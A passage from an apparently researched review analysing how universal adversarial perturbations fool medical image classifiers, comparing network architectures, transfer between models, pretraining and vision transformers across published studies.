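| DenseNet 121 | 93.8% (12.0%) | 68.8% (1.3%) | 69.8% (3.9%) | 82.9% (10.2%) | 73.0% (3.6%) | 71.7% (4.1%) |
| DenseNet 169 | 93.8% (11.7%) | 50.3% (1.3%) | 67.6% (2.8%) | 84.2% (9.1%) | 72.3% (4.0%) | 71.3% (3.7%) |

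Every rate is more than five times its control, so none of the seven networks is safe. It is harder to tell from these rates whether some networks are safer than others, because many are close to the highest value the attack could be expected to reach.

### Rates near the ceiling

The VGG networks' fooling rates on chest X-rays were low, but they were about as high as possible for networks that give every image the same label, as both nearly did. Such a network is still right about half the time, while Inception V3 under attack was right on only about a fifth of the X-rays. This difference is not evidence of partial resistance in the VGG networks, because random guessing would also be right about half the time.

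The targeted attacks confirm that the VGG networks were easy to fool on this task. One pattern of 2%, half the size used in the table, made VGG16 label 95.6% of the X-rays normal, and another made it label 95.0% of them pneumonia.

On OCT scans, all seven rates under the L-infinity limit lie between 72.3% and 74.9%, just below the 75% ceiling. With 3,360 test images, chance alone could produce a gap of about two percentage points between two equally vulnerable networks, so these rates can't be used to rank the networks. If anything, the VGG networks were slightly easier to fool than the others, since they have the two highest rates under the L2 limit and two of the three highest under the L-infinity limit.

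The non-targeted algorithm reached a rate of only 50.3% on DenseNet 169 under the L2 limit, but it missed a pattern that fools this network about as often as the others. A targeted pattern under the same limit raised the share of scans that DenseNet 169 labelled CNV from about 24% to 92.7%, so it must have changed at least 68% of the labels.

On skin lesions, the ceiling depends on the dominant class. Hirano and colleagues report that VGG16 labelled most perturbed lesions benign keratosis under the L2 limit. They did not calculate a ceiling, but one follows from their class counts. Benign keratosis accounts for 335 of the 3,015 test photographs, so a model that gave every photograph this label would have a fooling rate of about

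$$1 - \frac{335}{3015} \approx 88.9\%$$

VGG16's actual fooling rate was 87.6%. Inception V3's dominant classes were the rarer actinic keratosis and dermatofibroma, so its ceiling is 97% to 99%, and its actual rate was 92.2%. VGG16 came closer to its ceiling than Inception V3 did, and its fooling rate may be lower only because its dominant class is more common.

The 88.9% is an estimate based on how many photographs show benign keratosis, whereas the exact ceiling depends on how many clean photographs VGG16 labelled that way. Under weak random noise, VGG16 labelled 71.7% of the photographs as ordinary moles, although only 66.9% are. It probably used some of the other labels too rarely, which would put the true ceiling about a percentage point higher.

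The effect of random noise, used as a control, varied more between architectures than the effect of the attacks. Under the L2 limit, noise changed about 5% of the VGG networks' labels for skin images, but 12% to 17% of the other five networks' labels. This lower sensitivity did not hold on X-rays, where noise changed more labels for VGG19 than for Inception V3.

The networks' ranking by fooling rate also changes with the type of limit on the perturbation's size. On skin lesions, the two DenseNets share the second-highest fooling rate under the L2 limit but have the two lowest under the L-infinity limit, below both VGG networks. The change could come from different dominant classes or a weaker search for perturbations under one limit, but it is hard to explain if some architectures are simply more robust than others.

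### Clearer differences in targeted attacks

A targeted success rate can reach 100% for any network and any label, so it compares networks more fairly than the fooling rate does. The next table gives Hirano and colleagues' targeted success rates under the L2 limit, with patterns of 2% for skin lesions and X-rays and 6% for OCT. The figures in brackets are the estimated share of other images switched to the target label, corrected as before.

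| Network | Ordinary mole | Melanoma | Normal retina | CNV | Normal X-ray | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 93.3% (81%) | 94.4% (94%) | 84.1% (79%) | 95.9% (95%) | 96.1% (92%) | 93.3% (87%) |
| VGG16 | 89.6% (63%) | 40.4% (35%) | 32.4% (9%) | 97.7% (97%) | 95.6% (91%) | 95.0% (90%) |
| VGG19 | 91.6% (70%) | 64.6% (61%) | 41.2% (21%) | 97.5% (97%) | 97.6% (95%) | 95.2% (91%) |
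| ResNet50 | 97.9% (94%) | 92.4% (91%) | 84.9% (80%) | 98.5% (98%) | 95.7% (91%) | 95.2% (91%) |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 92.4% (81%) | 97.3% (97%) | 84.5% (79%) | 96.2% (95%) | 98.3% (96%) | 93.9% (89%) |
| DenseNet 121 | 92.1% (77%) | 90.5% (89%) | 41.8% (22%) | 88.1% (84%) | 94.8% (89%) | 92.0% (85%) |
| DenseNet 169 | 92.9% (79%) | 92.9% (92%) | 41.7% (22%) | 92.7% (90%) | 95.7% (91%) | 93.1% (87%) |

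Hirano's group summarised these results as success rates above 85% regardless of architecture, with some exceptions, but these are large. When the target was melanoma, the attack made VGG16 classify about a third of the other images as melanoma and VGG19 about three-fifths, compared with about nine-tenths or more for the remaining networks. When the target was a normal retina, three networks classified about 80% of the other images as normal, but the VGG networks and DenseNets did so for only 9% to 22%.

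These differences are too large to be due to the choice of test images, and they would matter to patients. An attacker using a 6% pattern to hide retinal disease would succeed on about four in five diseased scans if the clinic used this ResNet50, and on about one in ten if it used this VGG16.

The differences also depend on the target label. With patterns of the same size, VGG16 is the hardest network to push towards a normal retina but the second easiest to push towards CNV. If a clinic chose VGG16 because it rarely missed disease under attack, an attacker could still easily make it report CNV in nearly everyone.

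### The same attacks with larger patterns

In their study of everyday photographs, Minagi and colleagues also reported attacks using patterns computed from medical images, at larger sizes than in the targeted table above. They attacked Inception V3, ResNet50 and VGG16, three of the seven trained networks. When the pattern size rose from 2% to 4%, the success rate for melanoma on VGG16 rose from 40.4% to 97.6%. The other two networks reached 97.1% and 97.7% at 4%. If the pattern is spread evenly over the photograph, this doubling raises the change to each pixel value from about 3 to about 7 grey levels.

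For a normal retina, the attack's success rate against VGG16 rose from 32.4% to 98.6%. This comparison is less controlled because Minagi and colleagues used an L-infinity limit of 8%, which lets every pixel change by about 20 grey levels, while the earlier L2 limit allowed about 3 if the pattern was spread evenly. The gap between the architectures closed here as well, with a success rate of at least 97.1% for all six target labels on all three networks.

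Architecture can therefore look decisive when networks are compared at one perturbation size and irrelevant at a larger one, and both results are correct for their size. The architecture (or at least the particular trained network) seems to affect how large a pattern the attacker needs. For VGG16 and melanoma, the pattern had to be at most twice as large. Neither of the 2022 studies included the DenseNets, so it is unknown whether a slightly larger pattern would also overcome their resistance to the "normal retina" attack.

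### A different search gives a different order

In the black-box study, Koga and Takemoto attacked the same three networks using only confidence scores. Their results, with random controls in brackets, do not support the view that VGG16 is relatively robust. All patterns had a relative size of 4% (8% for OCT), and the targeted ones were limited by L2 norm (L-infinity for OCT).

| Attack | Inception V3 | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
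|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted: skin, L2 | 78.8% (13.6%) | 71.9% (11.1%) | 76.6% (5.3%) |
| Non-targeted: skin, L-infinity | 65.6% (10.2%) | 33.9% (8.6%) | 38.9% (3.6%) |
| Non-targeted: OCT, L2 | 31.7% (1.6%) | 5.5% (1.3%) | 40.9% (0.7%) |
| Non-targeted: OCT, L-infinity | 44.9% (3.3%) | 69.3% (4.3%) | 75.1% (2.0%) |
| Non-targeted: X-ray, L2 | 41.8% (2.1%) | 51.5% (5.9%) | 50.0% (1.8%) |
| Non-targeted: X-ray, L-infinity | 44.1% (2.6%) | 50.9% (6.2%) | 50.0% (2.4%) |
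| Targeted: ordinary mole | 63.8% (64.8%) | 76.0% (66.6%) | 80.0% (72.4%) |
| Targeted: melanoma | 60.9% (10.4%) | 81.2% (10.6%) | 79.0% (7.7%) |
| Targeted: normal retina | 27.3% (27.2%) | 28.6% (28.3%) | 25.1% (26.5%) |
| Targeted: CNV | 92.2% (25.2%) | 93.5% (24.8%) | 97.9% (24.6%) |
| Targeted: normal X-ray | 67.1% (54.4%) | 53.8% (57.6%) | 97.4% (51.5%) |
| Targeted: pneumonia | 91.8% (45.9%) | 97.6% (42.4%) | 97.1% (48.5%) |

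VGG16 was easier to fool than Inception V3 in nine of the twelve attacks. The difference was largest for the attack that hides pneumonia, which made VGG16 label 97.4% of the X-rays normal but had only a moderate effect on Inception V3 and none on ResNet50. Half of the 340 test X-rays showed pneumonia, so VGG16 must have missed at least 161 of the 170 cases. The conclusion that an attacker without access to gradients can hardly hide disease therefore holds for Inception V3 but not for VGG16 on X-rays.

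A single low rate can be misleading. On OCT scans under the L2 limit, only 5.5% of ResNet50's labels changed, which would make it by far the most robust of the three networks. But under the L-infinity limit the rate was 69.3%, well above that of Inception V3, and Hirano's group had used gradients to reach 71.2% on ResNet50 with a smaller L2 pattern. The random search under the L2 limit therefore missed a weakness that the network does have.

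The number of images available to the attacker also affects how the architectures rank. With 100 skin photographs, the black-box patterns changed more than 50% of the labels from Inception V3 and VGG16 but only about 30% of those from ResNet50. With 500 photographs, the rate exceeded 60% for all three. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* found that the effect of sample size depends heavily on the attack algorithm. With only 500 everyday photographs, the 2017 algorithm's fooling rate on AlexNet dropped from 84% to 49%, while the rate for the paper's own method dropped by about one point. A network may therefore look robust because it was tested with an older algorithm that works poorly with few images.

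When Minagi and colleagues computed patterns from everyday photographs, the order of vulnerability changed again. On skin lesions, the fooling rate was about 80% for Inception V3, 70% for ResNet50 and 30% to 50% for VGG16. On OCT scans, it was 60% to 70% for ResNet50 and VGG16, and 40% to 60% for Inception V3. On X-rays, it was about 50% for all three, which is the one-class ceiling.

Two of their targeted attacks largely failed, each on a different network. The attack aimed at melanoma made VGG16 label only 10.5% of the lesions as melanoma, compared with 8.8% under random noise. The paper's text attributes this failure to ResNet50, but its table shows 96.0% for ResNet50, and the same sentence also lists ResNet50 among the networks at about 95%. The attack aimed at CNV made ResNet50 label only 35.5% of the OCT scans as CNV, compared with 98.3% for VGG16.

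Patterns of the same size computed from medical images succeeded more than 97% of the time in both cases, so these failures do not show that the networks are robust to attacks targeting those labels. The algorithm may be responsible. If a single step rarely makes VGG16 classify a photograph as melanoma, the algorithm will discard most steps and the pattern will hardly grow. Minagi and colleagues did not test this.

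### Which label dominates

If a dominant class were a property of an architecture, the same network should favour the same label under different attacks. The table compares the dominant classes that the three studies report for non-targeted attacks. The entries for the 2021 study are for attacks under the L2 limit, with a dash where the paper names no dominant class. The entries for the photograph study are for ImageNet photographs.

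| Task | Network | Gradients, medical images (2021) | Confidence scores (black-box) | Gradients, everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Inception V3 | Actinic keratosis, dermatofibroma | Benign keratosis | Melanoma |
| Skin | ResNet50 | – | Melanoma | Melanoma |
| Skin | VGG16 | Benign keratosis | Basal cell carcinoma, benign keratosis | Benign keratosis |
| OCT | Inception V3 | CNV | CNV, diabetic swelling | Drusen |
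| OCT | ResNet50 | Diabetic swelling | CNV | Drusen |
| OCT | VGG16 | – | CNV | CNV |
| X-ray | Inception V3 | None (labels swapped) | Pneumonia | Normal |
| X-ray | ResNet50 | – | Pneumonia | Normal |
| X-ray | VGG16 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Normal |

VGG16 comes closest to having dominant classes of its own, since benign keratosis was its dominant class on skin lesions under all three attacks. On X-rays, however, the dominant class depends more on the attack than on the network. According to the preprint *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, the search with confidence scores drove all three networks to "pneumonia", and the photograph-based patterns drove them all to "normal".

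Small changes to an attack can change the label a model gives most often to perturbed images. In a 2021 study, VGG16 labelled most perturbed X-rays as pneumonia under the L2 limit but as normal under the L-infinity limit, while VGG19 labelled them as normal most often under both. Minagi and colleagues found that ResNet50 labelled perturbed skin lesions most often as melanoma when the attack used photographs from ImageNet, and as benign keratosis when it used photographs from Open Images.

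It is risky to predict the harm from the architecture alone. The two VGG16 patterns from 2021 have almost the same fooling rate on X-rays, 49.8% and 50.0%, but one makes the model diagnose pneumonia in nearly every healthy person and the other makes it miss nearly every patient who has it.

### Does depth explain the differences?

Hirano and colleagues attributed the apparent robustness of VGG16 and VGG19 to their having fewer layers than the other networks. They wrote that shallower networks are more robust to adversarial attacks on the same task, citing *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015). The experiment in that paper was very different from a comparison of VGG with DenseNet.

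Tabacof and Valle compared two classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST: logistic regression, a shallow classifier that computes one weighted sum of the pixels per digit, and a small deep network with two convolutional layers. They computed 125 image-specific perturbations for each classifier, then added random noise to the altered digits to see whether the correct label would return. A little noise restored the correct label more often for logistic regression, but a lot of noise left more of its images with a wrong label. The researchers concluded that the shallow classifier "seems more robust", though its error rate was about 7.5%, against 0.8% for the deep network.

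VGG16 is far deeper than either of these classifiers, so the experiment provides little evidence about the difference between 16 layers and 50 or more. It also used image-specific perturbations, which affect a network differently from universal ones.

The 2021 results offer a better test of the depth explanation. DenseNet 121 and DenseNet 169 are named for their number of layers, so if depth increased vulnerability, both should be more vulnerable than ResNet50, which has 50 layers. In the non-targeted attacks, both had lower fooling rates than ResNet50 in every case except skin lesions under the L2 limit. When the target was a normal retina, their rates of about 42% were close to VGG19's 41.2% and about half of ResNet50's 84.9%.

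Within a family, deeper networks were not consistently more vulnerable. VGG19 was easier than the shallower VGG16 to push towards melanoma (64.6% against 40.4%) and a normal retina (41.2% against 32.4%). But DenseNet 169, which has 48 more layers than DenseNet 121, was no more vulnerable in five of the six non-targeted results, so depth alone doesn't explain the pattern. Shortcuts between layers don't explain it either, because DenseNets use them most extensively and VGG networks don't use them, yet both families were hard to push towards a normal retina.

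VGG shows no general advantage on everyday photographs either. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* attacked four ImageNet networks under an L2 limit, using six texture settings for the pattern. VGG19 had a higher fooling rate than ResNet50 and DenseNet 121 at all six. At the most effective setting for each network, the rates were 97.7% for VGG19, 93.3% for ResNet50 and 89.4% for DenseNet 121. ImageNet has a thousand labels, so the one-class ceiling is above these rates and the comparison is less distorted than the medical ones. The texture setting mattered more than the network, with DenseNet 121's rate ranging from 52.4% to 89.4%.

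The number of adjustable weights is another possible explanation. *Susceptibility of Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Segmentation Models* (2024) tested this on four networks that outline structures in images of the digestive tract, using the one-step image-specific attack of Goodfellow and his co-authors. It measured performance by the Dice score, which is 1 when the network's outline matches the true one exactly and 0 when they do not overlap. Two networks of nearly equal size, with 67 and 68 million weights, both scored about 0.80 on clean images but fell to 0.46 and 0.38 under the most damaging version of the attack. A network with 96 million weights was the least affected of the four when the attack used one loss function, but the second most affected when it used another. The paper concludes that more weights do not necessarily make a network more vulnerable.

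Hirano and colleagues thought VGG was more robust but did not recommend it as a protection. They considered the reduction in attack success rates limited and expected simpler networks to be less accurate.

### The same architecture without pretraining

Minagi and colleagues retrained Inception V3 from random starting weights to see what pretraining contributed. The new network was about as accurate as the pretrained one on OCT scans (95.3%) and X-rays (97.8%), but less accurate on skin lesions (79.2% against 87.7%). The table compares the fooling rates of patterns computed from medical images, with random controls in brackets. The OCT figures use the L-infinity limit and the others use the L2 limit.

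| Task | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 92.2% (14.1%) at size 4% | 92.7% (7.3%) at size 8% |
| Retinal OCT | 73.9% (3.4%) at size 6% | 74.5% (9.9%) at size 16% |
| Chest X-ray | 81.7% (2.4%) at size 4% | 45.9% (0.4%) at size 8% |

Without pretraining, Inception V3's fooling rate on X-rays was 36 percentage points lower, even though the perturbation was twice as large. The seven pretrained architectures differed by at most 32 points under the same limit. Changing the training therefore moved Inception V3 from the highest X-ray fooling rate of the seven to below the lowest.

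The one-class ceiling weakens this comparison. A rate of 45.9% could mean that the pattern moved about 92% of one class to the other label and changed no other predictions. In that case, the network without pretraining would have failed much as the VGG networks did, by giving nearly every X-ray the same label, while the pretrained network swapped the labels. Minagi and colleagues do not report the predicted labels for the network without pretraining, so it is unclear whether this happened.

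The attacks also differed. Hirano's group allowed up to 15 passes through the images, while Minagi and colleagues allowed only one. A single pass through 1,800 X-rays gives the algorithm less opportunity to build a pattern that changes predictions for both classes. Minagi and colleagues also tuned the step size separately for the networks without pretraining, and trained these networks for six times as many passes.

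Two other results are stronger evidence that pretraining matters. Random noise of 8% changed 0.4% of the X-ray labels (two images out of 540) from the network without pretraining, while 4% noise changed 2.4% from the pretrained network. Patterns made from ImageNet photographs changed only 22.2% of X-ray labels and 50.0% of skin lesion labels at 8% on the networks without pretraining, compared with about 50% and 80% at 4% on the pretrained networks. These rates are well below the ceilings, so a change of dominant class can't explain the reduction.

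On OCT scans and skin lesions, the patterns made from medical images worked as well against networks without pretraining as against pretrained ones, but they were at least twice as large. An OCT pattern of 16% can change every pixel by about 40 grey levels. Because the pattern sizes differed, the similar fooling rates do not show that the two kinds of network are equally vulnerable. Minagi and colleagues did not publish rates for the networks without pretraining at the smaller sizes, so the two cannot be compared directly.

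### One network per architecture

These studies represent each architecture with a single trained network per task. The 2022 studies reused the 2021 networks, except for newly trained Inception V3 networks without pretraining. VGG16's tendency to predict benign keratosis, for example, could therefore come from its architecture or from one particular set of weights, and its recurrence across three studies does not show which.

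The tables comparing architectures have no error bars. Koga and Takemoto repeated their search with different random seeds, but always against the same trained Inception V3 network, so the repeats don't show how much the result would change if the network were retrained.

Given the size of the test sets, the choice of test images alone could make the rates of two equally vulnerable networks differ by roughly 1.5 percentage points on skin lesions, 2 on OCT scans and 5 on X-rays. By this estimate, the X-ray rates of ResNet50 and the two DenseNets are practically the same, while the VGG networks' low rates for melanoma and a normal retina are far outside the margin. The estimate does not cover differences between training runs or between patterns computed from the same images, which may be larger.

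A fairer test of architecture would involve training several networks of each kind from different starting points and measuring targeted success over a range of pattern sizes. Hirano and colleagues plotted the fooling rate against size for Inception V3, but compared the other architectures at only one size per task. Curves for every network would show how large a pattern must be to succeed against each architecture, and whether two architectures differ more than two training runs of the same one.

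## Does a perturbation made for one architecture work on another?

Every architecture could be vulnerable to universal perturbations made for it, even if those perturbations didn't work on any other architecture. Hirano and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each of the seven networks they compared, so the high fooling rates they found are not evidence of transfer.

Whether perturbations transfer between architectures matters most to an attacker who doesn't know which model a hospital uses. If they transfer well, the attacker can compute one on any public network and use it against many hospitals, and a company gains little by keeping its model's weights secret. Otherwise, the attacker needs a copy of the hospital's model, or enough queries to it to run a search like the one in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*.

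### Everyday photographs

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one pattern for each of six ImageNet networks, under an L-infinity limit of 10, and tried every pattern on all six. Each row of the table shows the fooling rates of one pattern. The rate in brackets is for the network that the pattern was computed for, and the last column gives the average for the other five.

| Pattern from | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average on the others |
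|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | (93.7%) | 71.8% | 48.4% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% | 50.4% |
| CaffeNet | 74.0% | (93.3%) | 47.7% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 46.2% | 43.8% | (78.9%) | 39.2% | 39.8% | 45.5% | 42.9% |
| VGG-16 | 63.4% | 55.8% | 56.5% | (78.3%) | 73.1% | 63.4% | 62.4% |
| VGG-19 | 64.0% | 57.2% | 53.6% | 73.5% | (77.8%) | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 47.0% | 45.5% | (84.0%) | 47.1% |

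On average, a pattern made for one network changed 52% of another network's labels, while random patterns changed only 10% of CaffeNet's labels under an L2 limit. Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors called their perturbations "doubly universal" because they generalized across images and networks, and wrote that a pattern made for VGG-19 would probably fool an unknown network on a new image.

Perturbations transferred best between similar architectures. A perturbation made for either VGG-16 or VGG-19 changed about 73% of the other's labels. The rate was about the same between CaffeNet and VGG-F, which despite its name is a shallow network much like CaffeNet. Transfer could also be stronger in one direction than the other. The VGG-16 perturbation changed 63.4% of VGG-F's labels, but the VGG-F perturbation changed only 42.1% of VGG-16's. An attacker who can choose the source network would do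 better with VGG-16 or VGG-19 than with GoogLeNet.

### Medical images

Hirano and colleagues noticed that their patterns looked different for each architecture and suspected that the patterns would not transfer between architectures. They added the patterns computed on Inception V3 to images for the other six networks. The table gives the average fooling rates on those networks under the L2 limit, next to the average for the random controls.

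| Task | Inception V3 pattern on the other six | Random control on the other six | Inception V3 pattern on Inception V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | about 45% | 10.4% | 92.2% |
| Retinal OCT | about 2% | 1.0% | 70.2% |
| Chest X-ray | about 10% | 3.8% | 81.7% |

The skin result agrees with the 2017 paper. At 45%, it is slightly higher than the 42.9% that GoogLeNet's pattern averaged on other networks in 2017, and in both cases the pattern was about half as successful on other networks as on its own. Only the OCT and X-ray results conflict with the earlier work. Hirano and his co-authors nevertheless describe the skin result as weak transfer and conclude that universal perturbations are architecture-specific, contrary to the 2017 paper.

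On OCT scans, the transferred pattern changed about 67 of 3,360 labels, compared with 32 for random noise. An attacker would have no practical use for so small an effect. On X-rays, the pattern changed about 54 of 540 labels, compared with 20 for noise. If all 54 changes were in the same direction, the model would diagnose pneumonia in a fifth of the healthy patients or miss it in a fifth of those who have it. That would be harmful, but far from a complete failure. These figures are averages, so the rate could be higher on a close relative of Inception V3, such as Inception ResNet V2.

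The targeted patterns did not transfer. On the other networks, the shares of images labelled melanoma, CNV and pneumonia stayed close to the baselines of about 10%, 25% and 50%. The targeted skin and X-ray patterns were half the size of the non-targeted ones, which may have weakened them, but the targeted and non-targeted OCT patterns were the same size.

### Few classes, small patterns or a weak attack?

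Hirano and colleagues suggest that transfer may need more classes than the two to seven they used. A plausible reason is that ImageNet's thousand labels include more than a hundred dog breeds, so a pattern that disturbs a network in almost any way will change many labels. With only two labels, the pattern has to push images across one particular boundary, much as a targeted attack does. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues report that targeted universal perturbations, which succeed only when the network outputs one chosen label, also transfer poorly between most ImageNet networks, though better within a family.

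The three medical tasks only partly fit this explanation. The skin task had the most classes and the most transfer, but the four-class OCT task had less transfer than the two-class X-ray task.

The size of the patterns fits the order of the tasks better. When spread evenly over the pixels, the L2 allowance was largest for skin photographs and smallest for OCT scans, and transfer fell in the same order. In all three tasks, this per-pixel allowance was below the 10 grey levels allowed in 2017. Three tasks are too few to establish that size is the cause, but trying larger OCT patterns on the other networks would be an easy test.

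A stronger algorithm might also improve transfer, but not reliably. Zhang and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that universal perturbations which work better on their own network also work better on others, though their results for patterns computed on VGG-19 include large exceptions. The 2017 pattern fooled VGG-19 on 77.8% of images and ResNet-152 on 58.0%. Two later methods fooled VGG-19 on 94.0% and 92.5% of images and the closely related VGG-16 on more than 83%, but ResNet-152 on only 36.4% and 35.4%. One of the two was designed specifically to transfer well. A stronger attack can evidently fit its source network too closely. The OCT pattern may have done so, since it came close to the one-class ceiling on Inception V3 and had almost no effect on the other networks.

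The choice of source network could also matter, but it is unlikely to explain a rate of 2%. Inception V3 belongs to the same family as GoogLeNet, the poorest source in the 2017 table, yet even GoogLeNet's perturbation fooled each of the other networks on at least 39% of images.

To show that a perturbation is specific to an architecture, the researchers would also have needed to test it on a second Inception V3 trained from a different starting point. Park and colleagues found that transfer can be poor even between two such copies of one architecture. If the medical perturbations are equally specific to one set of weights, changing the architecture may have contributed little to their failure to transfer. Medical developers mostly choose from a handful of public architectures, so an attacker could prepare one perturbation for each, but this would work only if a perturbation also fools other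 networks of the same architecture.

### What image-specific attacks reveal about transfer

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) ran the comparisons missing from the 2021 study, but with image-specific perturbations. They trained several copies each of Inception V3 and DenseNet 121 on three tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease in colour photographs of the retina, recognising 14 kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays, and detecting cancer spread in microscope images of lymph nodes. The source and target networks were always separate copies, even when they had the same architecture.

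They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which for a single disease is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, a model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a model that scores every diseased image below every healthy one has an AUC of 0. The perturbations changed pixel values by at most about 2.5 grey levels. As a control, the researchers shuffled each perturbation's values at random across the image. The shuffled perturbations lowered the average AUC by no more than 0.01.

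| Source and target networks | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pretrained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pretrained, different architecture | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Not pretrained, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Not pretrained, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Not pretrained, different architecture | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

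Attacks transferred less well between different architectures in every comparison, but pretraining could matter more. On retinal photographs, attacks between different pretrained architectures did more damage than attacks between networks of the same architecture without pretraining. When the architectures differed and only the target was pretrained, the target's AUC on these images stayed at 0.86. An attacker choosing a source network therefore has to guess how the target was trained as well as its architecture.

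Pretraining seemed to increase transfer in the tasks where it also improved performance on clean images. It raised the AUC on clean images by 0.08 on the retina and 0.03 on X-rays, and transfer rose in both tasks, more so on the retina. On lymph nodes, pretraining did not improve performance, and transfer fell. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks keep some features they learned from everyday photographs, which brings their decision boundaries closer together. Identical starting weights can't be the whole reason, because Inception V3 and DenseNet 121 do not share any. The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from only three tasks.

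The training images also affected how well attacks transferred. Bortsova et al. split each dataset into two halves with no patients in common and trained networks on each half without pretraining. When the source and target had the same architecture, training them on different halves instead of the same one raised the target's AUC under attack from 0.44 to 0.56 for retinal images, from 0.48 to 0.56 for X-rays and from 0.41 to 0.67 for lymph node images. For X-rays and lymph node images, changing the architecture protected the target more than changing the data did. When the architectures already differed, changing the data made a substantial difference only for retinal images.

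### What carries over to universal perturbations

These results weaken Hirano and colleagues' second explanation, that greyscale images hinder transfer. In Bortsova and colleagues' tests on greyscale chest X-rays, perturbations from a pretrained Inception V3 lowered the AUC of a pretrained DenseNet 121 from 0.78 to 0.48 with the one-step attack and to 0.56 with an iterative version. DenseNet 121 is also one of the six networks in the 2021 test, where the universal patterns from Inception V3 changed only about 10% of the X-ray labels on average. The lymph-node images are in colour, yet they showed the least transfer between pretrained networks.

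Differences in pretraining or medical training images cannot explain the low transfer rates that Hirano and colleagues reported in 2021, because their seven networks shared both. Both conditions generally favoured the attacker in the image-specific experiments. A real attacker would rarely have a hospital's training images, and might see even less transfer.

The amount of transfer seen with image-specific attacks does not carry over to universal perturbations. A universal perturbation needs a weakness that two networks share on most images, while an image-specific attack can use one they share on a single image. Minagi and colleagues tested networks with and without pretraining, but they computed each universal perturbation on the network they attacked, so their experiments don't measure transfer.

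AUC and changed labels also measure success differently. If a universal pattern raised the pneumonia score of every X-ray by the same amount, the model could label every patient as having pneumonia, but the AUC would not change because the images would stay in the same order. To compare the two kinds of attack fairly, a study would have to report both measures for each, on the same networks.

### Several source models at once

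If a pattern fails to transfer because it fits one network too closely, an attacker can compute it on several networks together. With source models $f_1, \dots, f_m$ and losses $L_1, \dots, L_m$, the attacker looks for the pattern that does the most damage on average:

$$\max_{\|v\|_p \le \xi}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{x} L_j(x+v)$$

A direction that raises the loss of only one model raises this average only slightly, so the search tends to find weaknesses that the models share. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) uses this approach to make universal perturbations for CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, because relying on a single source model may limit transfer.

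*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* tests a variant on medical images in which the program switches to a randomly chosen source model every eight steps instead of averaging. With a larger pool of source models, the perturbation worked more evenly on models outside the pool but less well on each model inside it. The same trade-off appeared with a single source model. Without the random masking that kept it from fitting its source too closely, the perturbation did more damage to that source and less to other models. All seven models were vision transformers, so the experiment does not show whether pooling helps between convolutional networks.

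*Medusa* (2025) combines medical and general-purpose source models to attack systems that retrieve medical reports and images. It adds a penalty that encourages the perturbation to have the same effect on every source model. The paper does not describe the attack as universal. Curl and colleagues tested transfer on four medical datasets with seven attacks and five perturbation sizes. They computed each perturbation on a single source model and tested it only on models of the same broad type, convolutional or transformer.

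None of these studies computed a universal perturbation on several convolutional medical networks and tested it on another. The 2021 rates therefore show how well patterns from one Inception V3 transferred, and an attacker with several source networks might do better. The OCT task would be the most informative test, since the existing pattern barely outperformed noise there.

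## Are vision transformers and vision-language models harder to fool?

Hirano's group attacked only convolutional networks, so their results cannot show whether another architecture would resist. Vision transformers are the obvious candidate. They are increasingly common, and Wang and colleagues describe them as the dominant design in almost all foundation models for images. On everyday photographs, a universal perturbation computed for a transformer fools it about as often as one computed for a convolutional network fools that network. The clearer difference is that transformers are hard to fool with perturbations computed on convolutional networks.

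### How patches and attention could matter

A typical vision transformer cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16. It multiplies the 768 colour values of each patch, $x_i$, by a matrix of learned weights, $E$, to get a list of features. If an attacker adds a pattern whose values in that patch are $v_i$, the features become

$$E(x_i + v_i) = Ex_i + Ev_i$$

The shift $Ev_i$ does not depend on the image, so the pattern changes each patch's features in the same way in every scan. The first layer of a convolutional network has the same property, so neither design has an advantage at this step. But convolutional filters slide across the image in small steps, while the transformer applies $E$ only at fixed patch positions. A pattern computed for a transformer should therefore follow the patch grid, and one computed for sliding filters may work poorly on a transformer.

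The next step is attention, which replaces the features of each patch with a weighted average over all the patches:

$$h_i = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\,u_j \qquad\text{with}\qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l}\exp(s_{il})}$$

Here $u_j$ is a vector computed from patch $j$, and $s_{ij}$ is a score for how relevant patch $j$ is to patch $i$. If all 196 scores are equal, each patch has a weight of about 0.5%. If a perturbation raises one patch's score by 5, that patch's weight rises to 43%. The influence of a pattern that had this effect in every image would spread from one patch to the whole image in one layer. However, if the weight stays on the patches that show the disease, noise elsewhere will hardly matter.

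*CaptionFool* (2026), which presents a universal attack on image-captioning models, attributes the greater robustness of transformers to their use of relations between patches across the whole image. Wang and colleagues, however, point out that attackers can exploit the same relations between distant patches. The design alone therefore doesn't predict how well a transformer resists a perturbation computed for it.

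### Universal perturbations on everyday photographs

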